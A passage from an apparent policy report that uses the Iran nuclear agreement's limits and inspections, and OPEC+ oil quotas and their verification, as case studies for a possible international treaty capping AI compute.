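| Feed | Feed for 1 kg at 90% | Separative work for 1 kg | Share of the work already done | Time to make enough for a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | 193 | none | 13 months |
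| 3.67% | 27 kg | 69 | 64% | 4.5 months |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 18.5 | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4.5 | 98% | 9 days |

As the second column shows, the plant has already removed about 192 of the 217 kg of waste by the time uranium reaches 3.67 percent, so the later steps handle far less gas. *Another Dirac* (2010) compares the job to finding needles in a haystack, which gets easier as the hay disappears.

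These times are rough. Operators with plenty of natural uranium could finish sooner by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails. Leaving 0.4 percent would cut the work to about 170 units per kilogram and the time from 13 months to 11, but would require a third more feed. But cascades that Iran had piped for reactor fuel would not reach 90 percent in a single pass. The operators would have to run the gas through several times or connect the cascades to one another, and both take time.

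### What the agreement limited

EEAS's *Annex I*, the copy of the technical annex kept by the European Union's diplomatic service, contains the main limits:

| Subject | Limit | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines enriching uranium at Natanz | 5,060 IR-1, in no more than 30 cascades | 10 |
| Research with uranium | four advanced types, in small numbers, without accumulating enriched uranium | 10 |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 |
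| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67% | 15 |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | no enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 |
| Plutonium | no extraction from spent fuel | 15 |

The negotiators capped several quantities because Iran could have got around a limit on any one of them by increasing another. Under a cap on centrifuges alone, Iran could have kept enriching uranium to 3.67 percent and stockpiled the product. At 1 unit each, the 5,060 centrifuges would have produced almost 1,100 kg a year. Within about eight months, Iran would have had enough feed for one bomb and a breakout time of four and a half months.

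The 300 kg stock limit prevented this. It applied to the weight of the gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium, enough feed for roughly a quarter of a bomb. Starting with that stock would shorten the 13 months by only about two. But the permitted machines would reach the limit in ten weeks, so Iran had to dilute the surplus or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. The limit therefore depended on foreign buyers being able to take the surplus.

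A cap on the number of centrifuges also does little unless it restricts their type. Glaser lists an American centrifuge, the AC100, at 330 units a year. Sixteen of those would do more work than all 5,060 of Iran's machines, at 1 unit a year each. A cap on the number of chips would have the same weakness, which is why Scher and colleagues count in H100-equivalents. The research limits slowed Iran's progress toward better centrifuges. For example, Iran could test only one IR-5, and could not begin testing groups of up to 30 IR-6 machines until eight and a half years into the agreement.

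Iran could store its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them. It moved them to a hall at Natanz, where inspectors monitored them, and could use them as spares. The Washington treaty had required navies to sink or scrap their surplus ships. Storage was easier for Iran to accept than destruction, but it was also easier to reverse.

### How inspectors checked

Monitoring began with uranium ore concentrate. For 25 years, inspectors were to verify how much of it Iran produced or bought and track it to the conversion plant at Isfahan, which turns it into gas. To supply a hidden enrichment plant, Iran would have had to divert uranium before it reached Isfahan or find a secret source.

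Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily on request. They used cameras and electronic seals that report when somebody opens them. They also installed instruments that measure enrichment continuously. A detector on a pipe counts gamma rays from uranium-235, while gauges record the pressure and temperature, which a computer uses to calculate how much gas is present. The ratio of uranium-235 to total gas gives the enrichment level without the wait for a laboratory to test a sample.

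A third set of checks covered the centrifuges. For 20 years, inspectors were to count and number every rotor tube and bellows, the parts that are hardest to make. Iran also had to declare the equipment that produces them, such as flow-forming machines. A hidden plant would therefore have needed both undeclared uranium and undeclared rotors. Counting these parts is the closest parallel in the Iranian case to counting chips as they leave the factory.

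Sites that Iran had not declared came under a separate procedure. The IAEA had to explain its suspicion before asking to visit. If the two sides had not settled the matter within 14 days, a Joint Commission of the parties had up to 7 days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had 3 days to do it. Critics of the agreement often complained about the 24-day total. Traces of uranium are hard to remove from a building in that time, but a data center would leave no such residue, and 16 H100s could reach Scher and colleagues' lower threshold in only about 18 days.

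The commission could order access to a site by five votes out of eight. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union held five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access by voting together. After the United States withdrew, the four European members could no longer reach five votes on their own.

The extra monitoring cost €9.2 million a year (IAEA 2021), which is cheap by military standards. It was feasible because Iran's permitted program was small. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser) describes timely detection at commercial-scale plants as a substantial challenge. Bernstein puts Russia's total capacity at about 25 million units a year, enough to do the work for a bomb in under two hours, so even daily inspections would come too late. Large AI companies are closer to Russia's position than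 to Iran's, because their lawful capacity is already far above what a run forbidden under the strictest proposals would need.

### Compliance, and the American withdrawal

Iran cut back its nuclear program before the sanctions ended. Inspectors confirmed that it had eliminated 98 percent of its enriched uranium, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and stopped enriching at Fordow, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The IAEA then checked every quarter. Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* quotes Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, as saying that 16 consecutive reports verified Iran's compliance. Al-Ahed is a partisan outlet, but the IAEA's own reports support the claim, with one exception. In 2016 Iran twice exceeded the 130-ton limit on heavy water, which is used in a type of reactor that can make plutonium. The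 excess was less than a ton each time, and Iran shipped it out.

On May 8, 2018, President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the agreement. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or allied militias. American sanctions returned in full by November. Japan had to give two years' notice to end the Washington treaty, but the United States could leave this agreement in a day because it was a political understanding with no withdrawal clause. The text, in the copy published as USIP's *The Final Deal*, describes Iran's measures as "voluntary commitments".

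Iran stayed within the enrichment limits for another fourteen months while it pressed the Europeans to make up for the lost trade. In May 2019 the United States also threatened sanctions against anyone who took Iran's surplus enriched uranium in exchange for natural uranium. That cut off the exports Iran relied on to keep its stockpile under the limit. Iran could still have diluted the surplus or stopped enriching, but it chose to break the limits one at a time and said it would return to them if sanctions relief resumed.

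| Date | Limit | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2019 | 203 kg of uranium in stock | held 205 kg |
| July 8, 2019 | enrichment to 3.67% | enriched to about 4.5% |
| September 2019 | research without accumulation | began saving uranium from advanced machines |
| November 2019 | no enrichment at Fordow | restarted enrichment there |
| January 2020 | 5,060 machines | said it would no longer observe the limit |
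| January 2021 | enrichment to 3.67% | enriched to 20% |
| April 2021 | enrichment to 3.67% | enriched to 60% |

Iran's first breaches were small, easy to reverse and announced in advance. Later ones often followed attacks. Iran dropped the limit on centrifuges two days after an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani. It began enriching uranium to 20 percent after the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, and to 60 percent within a week of sabotage at Natanz.

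### Losing track of the machines

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and ended the extra monitoring agreed in 2015. From that month the IAEA had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Cameras kept recording for a time, but Iran held the footage. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the cameras after the IAEA's board criticized it for not explaining uranium traces at old undeclared sites.

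Inspectors could still enter the enrichment plants, because Iran's permanent safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires Iran to admit them. In December 2021, according to the Crisis Group, they confirmed that Iran was enriching uranium to 20 percent at Fordow with a cascade of 166 advanced IR-6 centrifuges. In January 2023 they discovered that Iran had changed the connections between two cascades there without telling them. The Crisis Group quotes an IAEA statement that called this a substantial change related to making highly enriched uranium. Samples from the plant contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, which Iran attributed to fluctuations in the process.

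In November 2024 Iran offered to stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, then about 182 kg. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) dismissed the offer because Iran could easily reverse the step and its breakout time, already very short, would not lengthen. The institute argued that the IAEA's board should censure Iran anyway. The board did so that week, and Iran sped up production. The IAEA estimated that by June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 percent and a total enriched uranium stock of 9,874.9 kg, nearly 49 times the 2015 limit.

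By the formula above, making 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent takes about 55,000 units of separative work. The 5,060 permitted machines would have needed almost eleven years to do this, but Iran did it in just over four, largely because it ran thousands of advanced machines of types that the agreement had allowed only in small tests.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the return of sanctions

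On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's 35-member board found that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned years of poor cooperation over undeclared material and sites, not the 2015 limits. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States attacked three nuclear sites on June 22, and the fighting stopped on June 24.

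When the attacks began, the IAEA halted inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement (IAEA, 2025). On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* (World Nuclear News) reports that the procedure took Iran's new internal rules into account without changing either side's legal obligations.

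The return of UN sanctions then ended the Cairo arrangement. Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear agreement in 2015, included a way to restore the council's earlier sanctions, known as snapback. Any party to the agreement could notify the council that another party was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The sanctions would then return unless the council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia and China couldn't block the sanctions, because their return needed no vote, but the United States, Britain or France could veto a resolution to keep them lifted.

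The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but most council members replied that it had given up the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany used it on August 28, 2025, and the sanctions returned on September 27, three weeks before the option expired. Snapback worked as its drafters intended but did not bring Iran back within the limits. The revived resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment, so on paper the 3.67 percent cap became a ban. Iran considers their revival void. Araghchi said talks with the Europeans were "no longer useful" after the sanctions returned, according to Dawn's *Tehran rules out IAEA access to bombed nuclear sites without deal* (2025).

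On November 20, 2025, the board demanded information about the uranium stock, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Inspectors had by then returned to many of the undamaged sites but to none of the bombed ones. They still believed that the enriched uranium was where Iran had stored it, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*.

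That belief became harder to support in February 2026, when the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had kept uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The agency asked to visit, and Iran answered that the site had been illegally attacked. American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on February 17 and 26. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped for a second time.

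### The position in November 2026

The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but no agreement followed. In September, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arab News. In October, Grossi asked the council for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

His report of November 13 said inspectors still could not locate the 440.9 kg or a further 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg before the strikes, and the other 8 kg is an estimate based on how the plants had been running. The IAEA estimates that the full 440.9 kg could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to JNS's *IAEA*.

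The IAEA has also never inspected the plant at Isfahan, and does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters that they believe it is in the tunnels. If an IR-6 centrifuge does about 5 separative work units a year, a common outside estimate, even a single cascade of 166 could enrich 60 percent uranium into enough weapons-grade material for a bomb in about eight weeks. Nobody outside Iran has shown that Iran is running such a cascade, and Iranian officials have said that enrichment has stopped.

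Since February, inspectors have entered only the Bushehr power station, which is not an enrichment plant. On November 29, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

### What failed, and in what order

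Measurement worked well while inspectors had access. They found that Iran had 205 kg of enriched uranium when the limit was 203 kg, and they discovered the altered pipes at Fordow. Before the bombing, they had physically checked 98 percent of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent. A missed violation of the limits was not the reason the American government left the agreement.

The exchange of limits for sanctions relief broke down in 2018. Iran began breaching the limits in 2019, the extra monitoring ended in 2021, and inspectors lost access to the enrichment plants with the strikes of 2025. Better monitoring instruments would not have prevented the 2018 breakdown, but they might have helped later. Remote seals and detectors can keep sending data abroad for a while after a government expels the inspectors, unless someone removes them or bombs the building.

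This record is much weaker on hidden capacity. The IAEA never resolved its questions about undeclared material at older sites, and it has not been able to count centrifuges since 2021. Inspectors can confirm what they saw at the declared plants, but they cannot rule out a store of rotors somewhere else.

Opponents of the agreement can also point out that it was due to weaken anyway. The limit on the number of machines would have lapsed in January 2026, and those on enrichment level and stock in January 2031. Iran could then have used more and better machines to cut its breakout time well below a year without breaching the agreement. Defenders answer that a delay of ten or fifteen years was worth having and left time to negotiate a successor, but the withdrawal came before either argument could be tested.

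### Whether inspections led to the attacks

Iran argues that inspections made it less safe. Israel attacked the day after the board's finding in June 2025. The second war began the day after an IAEA report identified Isfahan as a place of interest (Murphy, *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan*, February 27, 2026). Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*, an account sympathetic to Iran, claims that the attackers used such warnings to justify the attacks.

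The dates are right, but they don't show that the findings caused the attacks. Air campaigns on that scale take far longer than a day to prepare, and the IAEA reports before every quarterly board meeting. The findings could still have made the attacks easier to defend in public.

Iran's stronger argument is about how the information inspectors collect could be used. In a note that the state broadcaster IRIB published in November 2026, its mission in Vienna says that whatever inspectors learn will reach the United States, which sits on the IAEA's board, and that nothing guarantees Washington won't use it to choose targets. The mission also objects to a $20 million American reward for information about the nuclear program, and says the safeguards agreement contains no provisions for wartime. A compute treaty would run into the same problem, since an attacker could use a complete register of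 data centers to choose targets.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied on November 19 that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). They fear that other governments would start choosing which obligations to honor. They also cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The United States had itself bombed those sites, and Iran gives the American and Israeli attacks as its reason for refusing to admit inspectors.

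Grossi wrote to Tehran on November 12 that his inspectors would work to protect confidential information, according to The Business Times, and he proposed "gradual measures" toward normal inspections. But in a joint statement on November 18, Iran, Russia and China made full inspections conditional on an end to the attacks and threats and on credible assurances that neither would recur. The IAEA cannot give such assurances because it does not control what the American and Israeli governments do.

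## Production data: oil quotas in OPEC and OPEC+

Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in 1960 to coordinate their oil policies. OPEC has assigned production quotas to its members since 1982. Since late 2016 it has set most of its limits with Russia and other outside producers, in a larger group called OPEC+. That group pumped about 46 percent of the world's crude oil in 2025, according to US government estimates reported in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026).

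An oil quota limits how much a country may produce, but the country keeps its wells, so a member with spare capacity can exceed the quota quickly without building anything. Researchers can compare more than forty years of monthly output with the quotas, but they cannot tell from production data how much a member would have pumped without a quota.

### From baseline to target

Ministers set a production target by subtracting a cut from a baseline. The table gives some of the figures, in thousands of barrels a day, that OPEC (2019) published for the cuts starting in January 2019. The last column is calculated from the others.

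| Producer | Baseline | Cut | Target | Cut as a share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 11,421 | 230 | 11,191 | 2.0% |
| Mexico | 2,017 | 40 | 1,977 | 2.0% |
| Oman | 995 | 25 | 970 | 2.5% |
| OPEC members with targets | 26,749 | 812 | 25,937 | 3.0% |
| Ten producers outside OPEC | 18,320 | 383 | 17,937 | 2.1% |

For most countries, the baseline was their output in October 2018. Kuwait and Azerbaijan used September, and Kazakhstan used November. Libya, Iran and Venezuela had no target.

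When cuts are this small, the baseline matters much more than the cut. A country with a baseline of 1 million barrels a day gains 10,000 barrels if it bargains its cut down from 3 percent to 2. If it persuades the others to raise its baseline by 10 percent, it gains about 97,000.

Later agreements added further cuts, some for nearly all members and some for a smaller group that volunteered. By September 2026 that group had reversed a 2023 cut of 1.65 million barrels a day, according to Mint. A 2022 cut of about 2 million barrels a day was due to last until the end of 2026.

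### Estimating output from outside

The first committee to monitor the OPEC+ cuts consisted of five ministers, from Algeria, Kuwait, Venezuela, Oman and Russia, according to the text of the 2016 agreement reproduced by OPEC (2018). The committee had no inspectors at the wells and could not simply trust members' reports. In *OPEC Oil Production Data*, Mollet and Al Muhanna (2018), who work at a research center in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, explain that a member has reason to overstate its output when it wants a larger quota and to understate it when it wants to hide overproduction.

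OPEC therefore averages estimates from outside organizations, which it calls secondary sources. In 2018 there were six: the price-reporting agencies Platts and Argus, the publisher Energy Intelligence, the consultancy IHS Markit, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing governments. All six used roughly the same sum:

output = exports + domestic use + additions to storage

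Exports are the easiest part of production to estimate, since nearly all of OPEC's exported oil leaves by tanker. But a ship's tracking signal does not give the volume on board, so analysts assume a standard cargo for each class of ship. Iranian crews also often leave the signal off. Domestic use is harder to estimate. Saudi power stations burn between 300,000 and 650,000 barrels a day, depending on the season, and the government publishes the figure two months late. Iraq's oil ministry publishes no such figure. From September 2017 it reported the same total output, 4.36 million barrels a day, month after month, which Mollet and Al Muhanna regard as a strong sign of manipulation.

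The secondary sources also consult one another before they publish, so an average of six estimates contains less independent information than it seems. Even so, their monthly figures for OPEC's total output in 2016 differed by as much as 1.5 million barrels a day, more than the 1.2 million cut that OPEC agreed to that November. Mollet and Al Muhanna conclude that nobody can verify the estimates and that no better method exists.

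OPEC+ members also choose who measures their production. In March 2022 they removed the IEA from their list of secondary sources, and for some members the IEA's figures have since differed widely from those OPEC+ uses.

### Whether quotas change output

In the best-known sceptical study, *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the political scientist Jeff Colgan ran four tests of whether OPEC restrains its members, and OPEC failed all of them.

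In his first test, countries' output grew at almost the same rate in the five years before they joined as in the five years after. For the second, he compared quotas with the EIA's monthly output estimates from 1982 to 2009. The nine main members together exceeded their combined quota in 96 percent of months, by an average of 10 percent, or 1.8 million barrels a day. Algeria exceeded its quota every month, and even Iran, which had the best record, exceeded its quota in 72 percent of months. The economist James Smith put average overproduction at only 4 percent, using ostensibly the same data for a different period.

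A cartel could offset predictable cheating by setting lower quotas, so Colgan's third test measured whether output changed when quotas did. For the nine members together, changes in the quota explained 1.8 percent of the month-to-month variation in output. By his estimate, a cut of 100,000 barrels a day in the quota was associated with a fall of about 15,000 in production. The test compares changes in the same month, so it would miss cuts that members made early because they expected a lower quota, or late because of contracts already signed.

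To catch such slower effects, Colgan's fourth test compared depletion rates (the share of its proven reserves that a country pumps each year) across 42 producing states between 1980 and 2010. In a simple comparison, OPEC members depleted their oil about 4 percentage points more slowly than others. After he controlled for reserves per head, investment risk, war, sanctions and other factors, the difference shrank to 0.7 points and was no longer statistically significant.

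Colgan takes this as a lack of evidence that OPEC has an effect and does not claim to have proved that it has none. The distinction matters because the estimate is imprecise. His coefficient and its t-statistic imply a margin of error from about 2.6 points slower to 1.2 points faster. The world pumped only about 2 percent of its proven reserves in 2009, so a large effect would fit inside that range. The unexplained shortfall of members other than Saudi Arabia came to 1.6 million barrels a day that year, or 2 percent of the world market. Even if all of it were deliberate, Colgan considers it too little to have a major effect on prices.

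Other economists find a real effect. Robert Kaufmann and colleagues concluded in 2004 that OPEC's quotas, and how far members exceeded them, helped to predict oil prices. In a larger study, John Asker, Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker examined 13,248 oil fields from 1970 to 2014, as Site Selection's *Cause and Cartel Effect* reports. Companies in a competitive market would first pump the oil that is cheapest to extract, but Gulf states left cheap oil in the ground while companies elsewhere drilled expensive fields. The three economists estimated the extra cost at $744 billion and attributed 14 to 22 percent of it, roughly $105 billion to $163 billion, to market power.

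The results are compatible if a few rich producers hold back oil for their own reasons and the quotas add little. Colgan found weak signs that Saudi Arabia pumps more slowly than its circumstances would predict, and almost none for the other members. A state with large reserves and a small population has less need to sell everything now, whether or not it belongs to OPEC. Under a compute cap, the party with the most chips could likewise slow down for its own reasons. Total compute would then fall, and observers would credit the agreement.

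None of these studies covers OPEC+, which began later. Experts already agreed on little before then, as Levi remarks at the start of *Is OPEC a Paper Tiger?*, a critique of Colgan's paper.

### How baselines reward building and boasting

In the mid-1980s OPEC ministers considered using each member's reserves as one criterion for setting quotas. They never adopted a fixed formula, but declared reserves soon jumped. The approximate figures below are in billions of barrels.

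| Country | Before | After | Year of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 64 | 90 | 1985 |
| Abu Dhabi | 31 | 92 | 1988 |
| Iran | 49 | 93 | 1988 |
| Iraq | 47 | 100 | 1988 |
| Venezuela | 25 | 56 | 1988 |
| Saudi Arabia | 170 | 258 | 1990 |

The increases add up to about 300 billion barrels, and no discoveries of that size accompanied them. They came in a cluster soon after quotas became valuable, and several of the new figures then hardly changed for years while the countries kept pumping. Part of the increase can be explained innocently. Foreign oil companies had made the earlier estimates, often cautiously, so the national companies that took over the fields had grounds to revise them, and Venezuela began to count more of its heavy oil. Geologists are still unsure how much of the increase was real.

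Colgan divides output by reserves in his fourth test, so the inflated reserve figures also make a member's depletion look slower than it was. He repeated the test with alternative estimates of reserves and got similar results.

A baseline taken from recent output instead gives members an incentive to pump more. On September 28, 2016, OPEC's ministers agreed in outline to limit production but left the details until November 30. In October, OPEC's output reached a record 33.54 million barrels a day, according to S&P Global Platts' *OPEC October Output Surged to New Record* (2016). October then became the baseline for most members. The trade journal MEES (2016) calculated that November output was higher still, at 34.09 million, the fifth monthly record in a row. Part of the promised cut therefore only reversed growth from the previous few months.

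Members may not have raised output to inflate the baseline. A large part of November's rise came from an Angolan field returning from maintenance, and output had been climbing since the summer, before there was a deal to prepare for. Still, the two months of open negotiation gave members no reason to pump less.

By 2020 the ministers were setting some baselines according to a country's rank. For the large cut they made during the pandemic, they used October 2018 output as the baseline for every country except Saudi Arabia and Russia, according to the consultancy Globalshift. Those two each received a baseline of 11 million barrels a day. Using 2018 output favored countries whose production had since fallen and penalized any whose production had grown.

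The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was expanding its capacity, and in July 2021 it held up an OPEC+ agreement until the other members promised to raise its baseline from about 3.2 million barrels a day to 3.5 million. It won another 300,000 for 2025, which brought its required level to 3.519 million before voluntary cuts, according to a table published by Connaissance des Énergies. It produced about 3.4 million barrels a day that year from an estimated capacity of 4.2 million, so roughly a fifth of its capacity was idle. Some idle capacity is useful in an emergency, but the UAE's was also an expensive way to argue for a larger quota.

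Angola's fields, by contrast, were declining. OPEC+ set its 2024 target at 1.11 million barrels a day, but Angola wanted 1.18 million and left OPEC at the start of that year over the disagreement.

### The capacity review of 2026

OPEC+ tried to stop members from arguing over how much each could produce by hiring outside consultants to measure it. Consultants had already assessed some members in an earlier round that led to Angola's exit. In May 2025 ministers ordered a review of the whole group's capacity, and that November they approved the rules for it.

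The assessors review each country's maximum sustainable capacity, which is the average crude output it could reach within 90 days and sustain for a full year, allowing for planned maintenance, according to Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025). They also consider planned drilling and new projects, and members can have their figures updated every year. The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the process "rewards those who invest in their upstream", meaning wells and fields.

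One American firm would assess the capacity of 19 of the 22 members, according to Reuters' *OPEC+ holds oil output steady, agrees capacity mechanism* (2025). The other three, Russia, Venezuela and Iran, were under Western sanctions. A non-American firm would assess Russia and Venezuela, while Iran's figure would be its average output from August to October 2026, as estimated by OPEC's secondary sources. A country that knows in advance which months will count would normally pump as much as it can during them, but Iran was at war in those months, so the formula probably gave it a low figure.

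The American firm was DeGolyer and MacNaughton, a Texas petroleum consultancy. OPEC's secretary-general, Haitham al-Ghais, said in mid-November 2026 that its process was independent and objective, according to The Straits Times' *OPEC+ braces itself for difficult 2027 oil output talks*. Iraq and Kazakhstan told the group that their estimates were too low, according to the paper's *OPEC+ set to keep oil output unchanged*.

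The assessors put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, but Iraq says it can produce 5.2 million. Iraq was reportedly lobbying for a quota of 5.9 million, trade journalist Louise Waters writes in *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas*. Its quota for July 2026 was 4.38 million, according to Commersant's *OPEC oil production quota to increase by 188,000 bpd in July*.

If ministers cut every baseline by 5 percent, Iraq's target would be 4.655 million barrels a day with a baseline of 4.9 million, and 4.94 million with a baseline of 5.2 million. The difference of 285,000 barrels a day is worth roughly $7.3 billion a year at $70 a barrel. Iraq's oil ministry denies that Iraq means to leave, but the talks took place under that threat.

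Two wars made the dispute harder to settle. The American and Israeli war with Iran had closed or disrupted the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for most Gulf oil, since the end of February 2026, and Ukrainian attacks had damaged Russian facilities. Engineers can test how much a working field produces, but they have to guess how much an idle or damaged one could produce. Jorge Leon, an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy, pointed out that any country with a shortfall could now plausibly call it temporary.

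On November 29 ministers endorsed the results as the reference for 2027 quotas but put off using them. According to TASS's *OPEC+ Maximum Sustainable Production Capacity assessment to be over by April 2027*, several members asked for further talks with the consultants, the talks are to finish by the end of March, and a decision on output is due on June 6, 2027, or earlier if the market requires it. The ministers did not publish the country figures or name the countries that had objected, according to Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas*.

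It is unclear which limits apply in the meantime. Waters writes that the group extended the existing quotas for three months, but the oil analyst Rory Johnston (2026), in *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather*, found neither new targets nor an explicit extension of the old ones.

The quotas may restrain few members in early 2027. According to Waters, Rystad expects the 17 countries with quotas to pump about 32.3 million barrels a day in the first quarter, 2.15 million below their combined target. It expects demand for their oil to be 28.5 million, so the group would comply with its limits and still produce about 3.8 million barrels a day more than needed. Its compliance rate for those months would be high mostly because of war damage.

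The review narrowed the dispute to a 6 percent gap between Iraq and the consultants over one defined quantity. The reason for arguing remains, because the estimate still determines who may sell more.

### Punishing overproduction

OPEC has no court and cannot fine a member. Its strongest sanction has been Saudi Arabia's ability to flood the market. In the early 1980s, Saudi Arabia cut its output to support prices while other members pumped above their quotas. By the summer of 1985, it was producing less than a quarter of its 1980 output. It then gave up and more than doubled its production in 1986, and prices collapsed and stayed weak for the rest of the decade, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015).

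The punishment was expensive for Saudi Arabia as well. Its average output rose 44 percent, from about 3.4 million barrels a day in 1985 to 4.9 million in 1986, while the average price of crude fell from around $27.50 a barrel to $14.50. The value of its daily output therefore fell by roughly a quarter, from about $93 million to $71 million. Members that had kept to their quotas suffered along with those that had cheated, because a fall in the world price affects every exporter.

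The second case came in March 2020, when Russia refused to join deeper cuts. Saudi Arabia offered discounts and raised output by about 2 million barrels a day in April. Russia rejoined the agreement within weeks, and OPEC+ announced a cut of 9.7 million barrels a day from May, about a tenth of world supply.

The pandemic would have pushed prices down anyway, so the threat deserves less credit for this quick result than it seems to. World demand fell by an average of 9.6 million barrels a day over the year, according to a document hosted by Iran Open Data, and by much more than that in April. The extra Saudi oil was a small part of the surplus. Russia would have had good reason to resume negotiations even if Saudi Arabia had done nothing.

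A threat of this kind also requires spare capacity. The EIA estimates that Saudi Arabia could have produced 11.6 million barrels a day in 2025 but produced 9.3 million, leaving a fifth of its capacity unused. Whether such a threat deters anyone depends on how much the parties value later income, a question studied with formal models of repeated games.

OPEC+ handles ordinary breaches with compensation schedules. A country that has pumped too much promises to pump below its target in later months until it has made up the excess. The other members give up nothing, but the arrangement depends on the offender complying voluntarily. In May 2025 the group again urged overproducers to keep their promises, and Argus named Kazakhstan and Iraq as the most persistent.

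In November 2025 five members were due to raise output by a combined 85,000 barrels a day while Iraq and the UAE made compensation cuts of 140,000. Their total should have fallen by 55,000, but it rose by 40,000, according to the Reuters survey described in Kurdistan24's *OPEC Output Slips*. The amount of overproduction that Iraq and the UAE had to compensate for is also uncertain. OPEC's secondary sources put both countries close to their quotas at the time, while the IEA's estimates were much higher. If the IEA was right, the two countries were making up for only part of their overproduction.

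### Texas in the 1930s

Colgan notes that OPEC's founders modeled it on the Texas Railroad Commission. The commission was a state regulator that rationed oil output for about four decades and could use force.

In October 1930 drillers discovered the East Texas field, then the largest in the United States. Thousands of small owners pumped as fast as they could, because oil under one lease can flow to a neighbor's wells if the neighbor pumps first. The price fell from about a dollar a barrel to 15 cents or less. The Texas Railroad Commission set production limits in the spring of 1931, but many producers ignored them, and in July a federal court struck them down. In August Governor Ross Sterling declared martial law and sent more than a thousand National Guard troops to shut the wells.

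The US Supreme Court ruled in December 1932 that he had exceeded his powers. By then the Texas legislature had passed a law allowing the commission to limit output to what the market would take, which gave later orders a firmer legal basis.

Owners still smuggled oil produced above the limits, known as hot oil, into other states, where Texas had no authority. In 1933 Congress let the president ban such shipments. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in January 1935, and within seven weeks Congress passed a new ban, the Connally Hot Oil Act, which survived. A producer who exceeded the Texas limit now had to find a buyer inside Texas or commit a federal crime by shipping the oil out of state.

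Even this system based its quotas on a poor unit, the individual well. For years the commission gave each well in East Texas a daily allowance, so an owner who wanted a larger share drilled another well. By the end of the decade the field had about 25,000 wells, far more than needed to drain it. Courts and troops could make producers obey the quota, but the per-well allowance still rewarded extra drilling.

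OPEC has nothing comparable to the federal ban. Importing countries could in principle refuse oil pumped above a quota, as they refused undocumented coffee under a later agreement, but oil importers want more supply and lower prices.

### The UAE's exit and the war

The UAE announced on April 28, 2026, that it would leave OPEC and OPEC+, and it left three days later, on May 1. By contrast, Japan had to give two years' notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty. The UAE had been an OPEC member for 59 years, counting from when Abu Dhabi, its largest emirate, joined. Its departure cut OPEC's share of world crude production from 35 percent to 31 percent, based on 2025 figures.

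OPEC's secondary sources estimated that the UAE pumped 3.917 million barrels a day in September, according to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC*. That was 15 percent more than in February and 470,000 barrels a day more than its OPEC+ quota for May would have allowed. The IEA put September's output at 4.4 million. The state oil company said Reuters' data were wrong but did not say which figures it disputed or provide its own.

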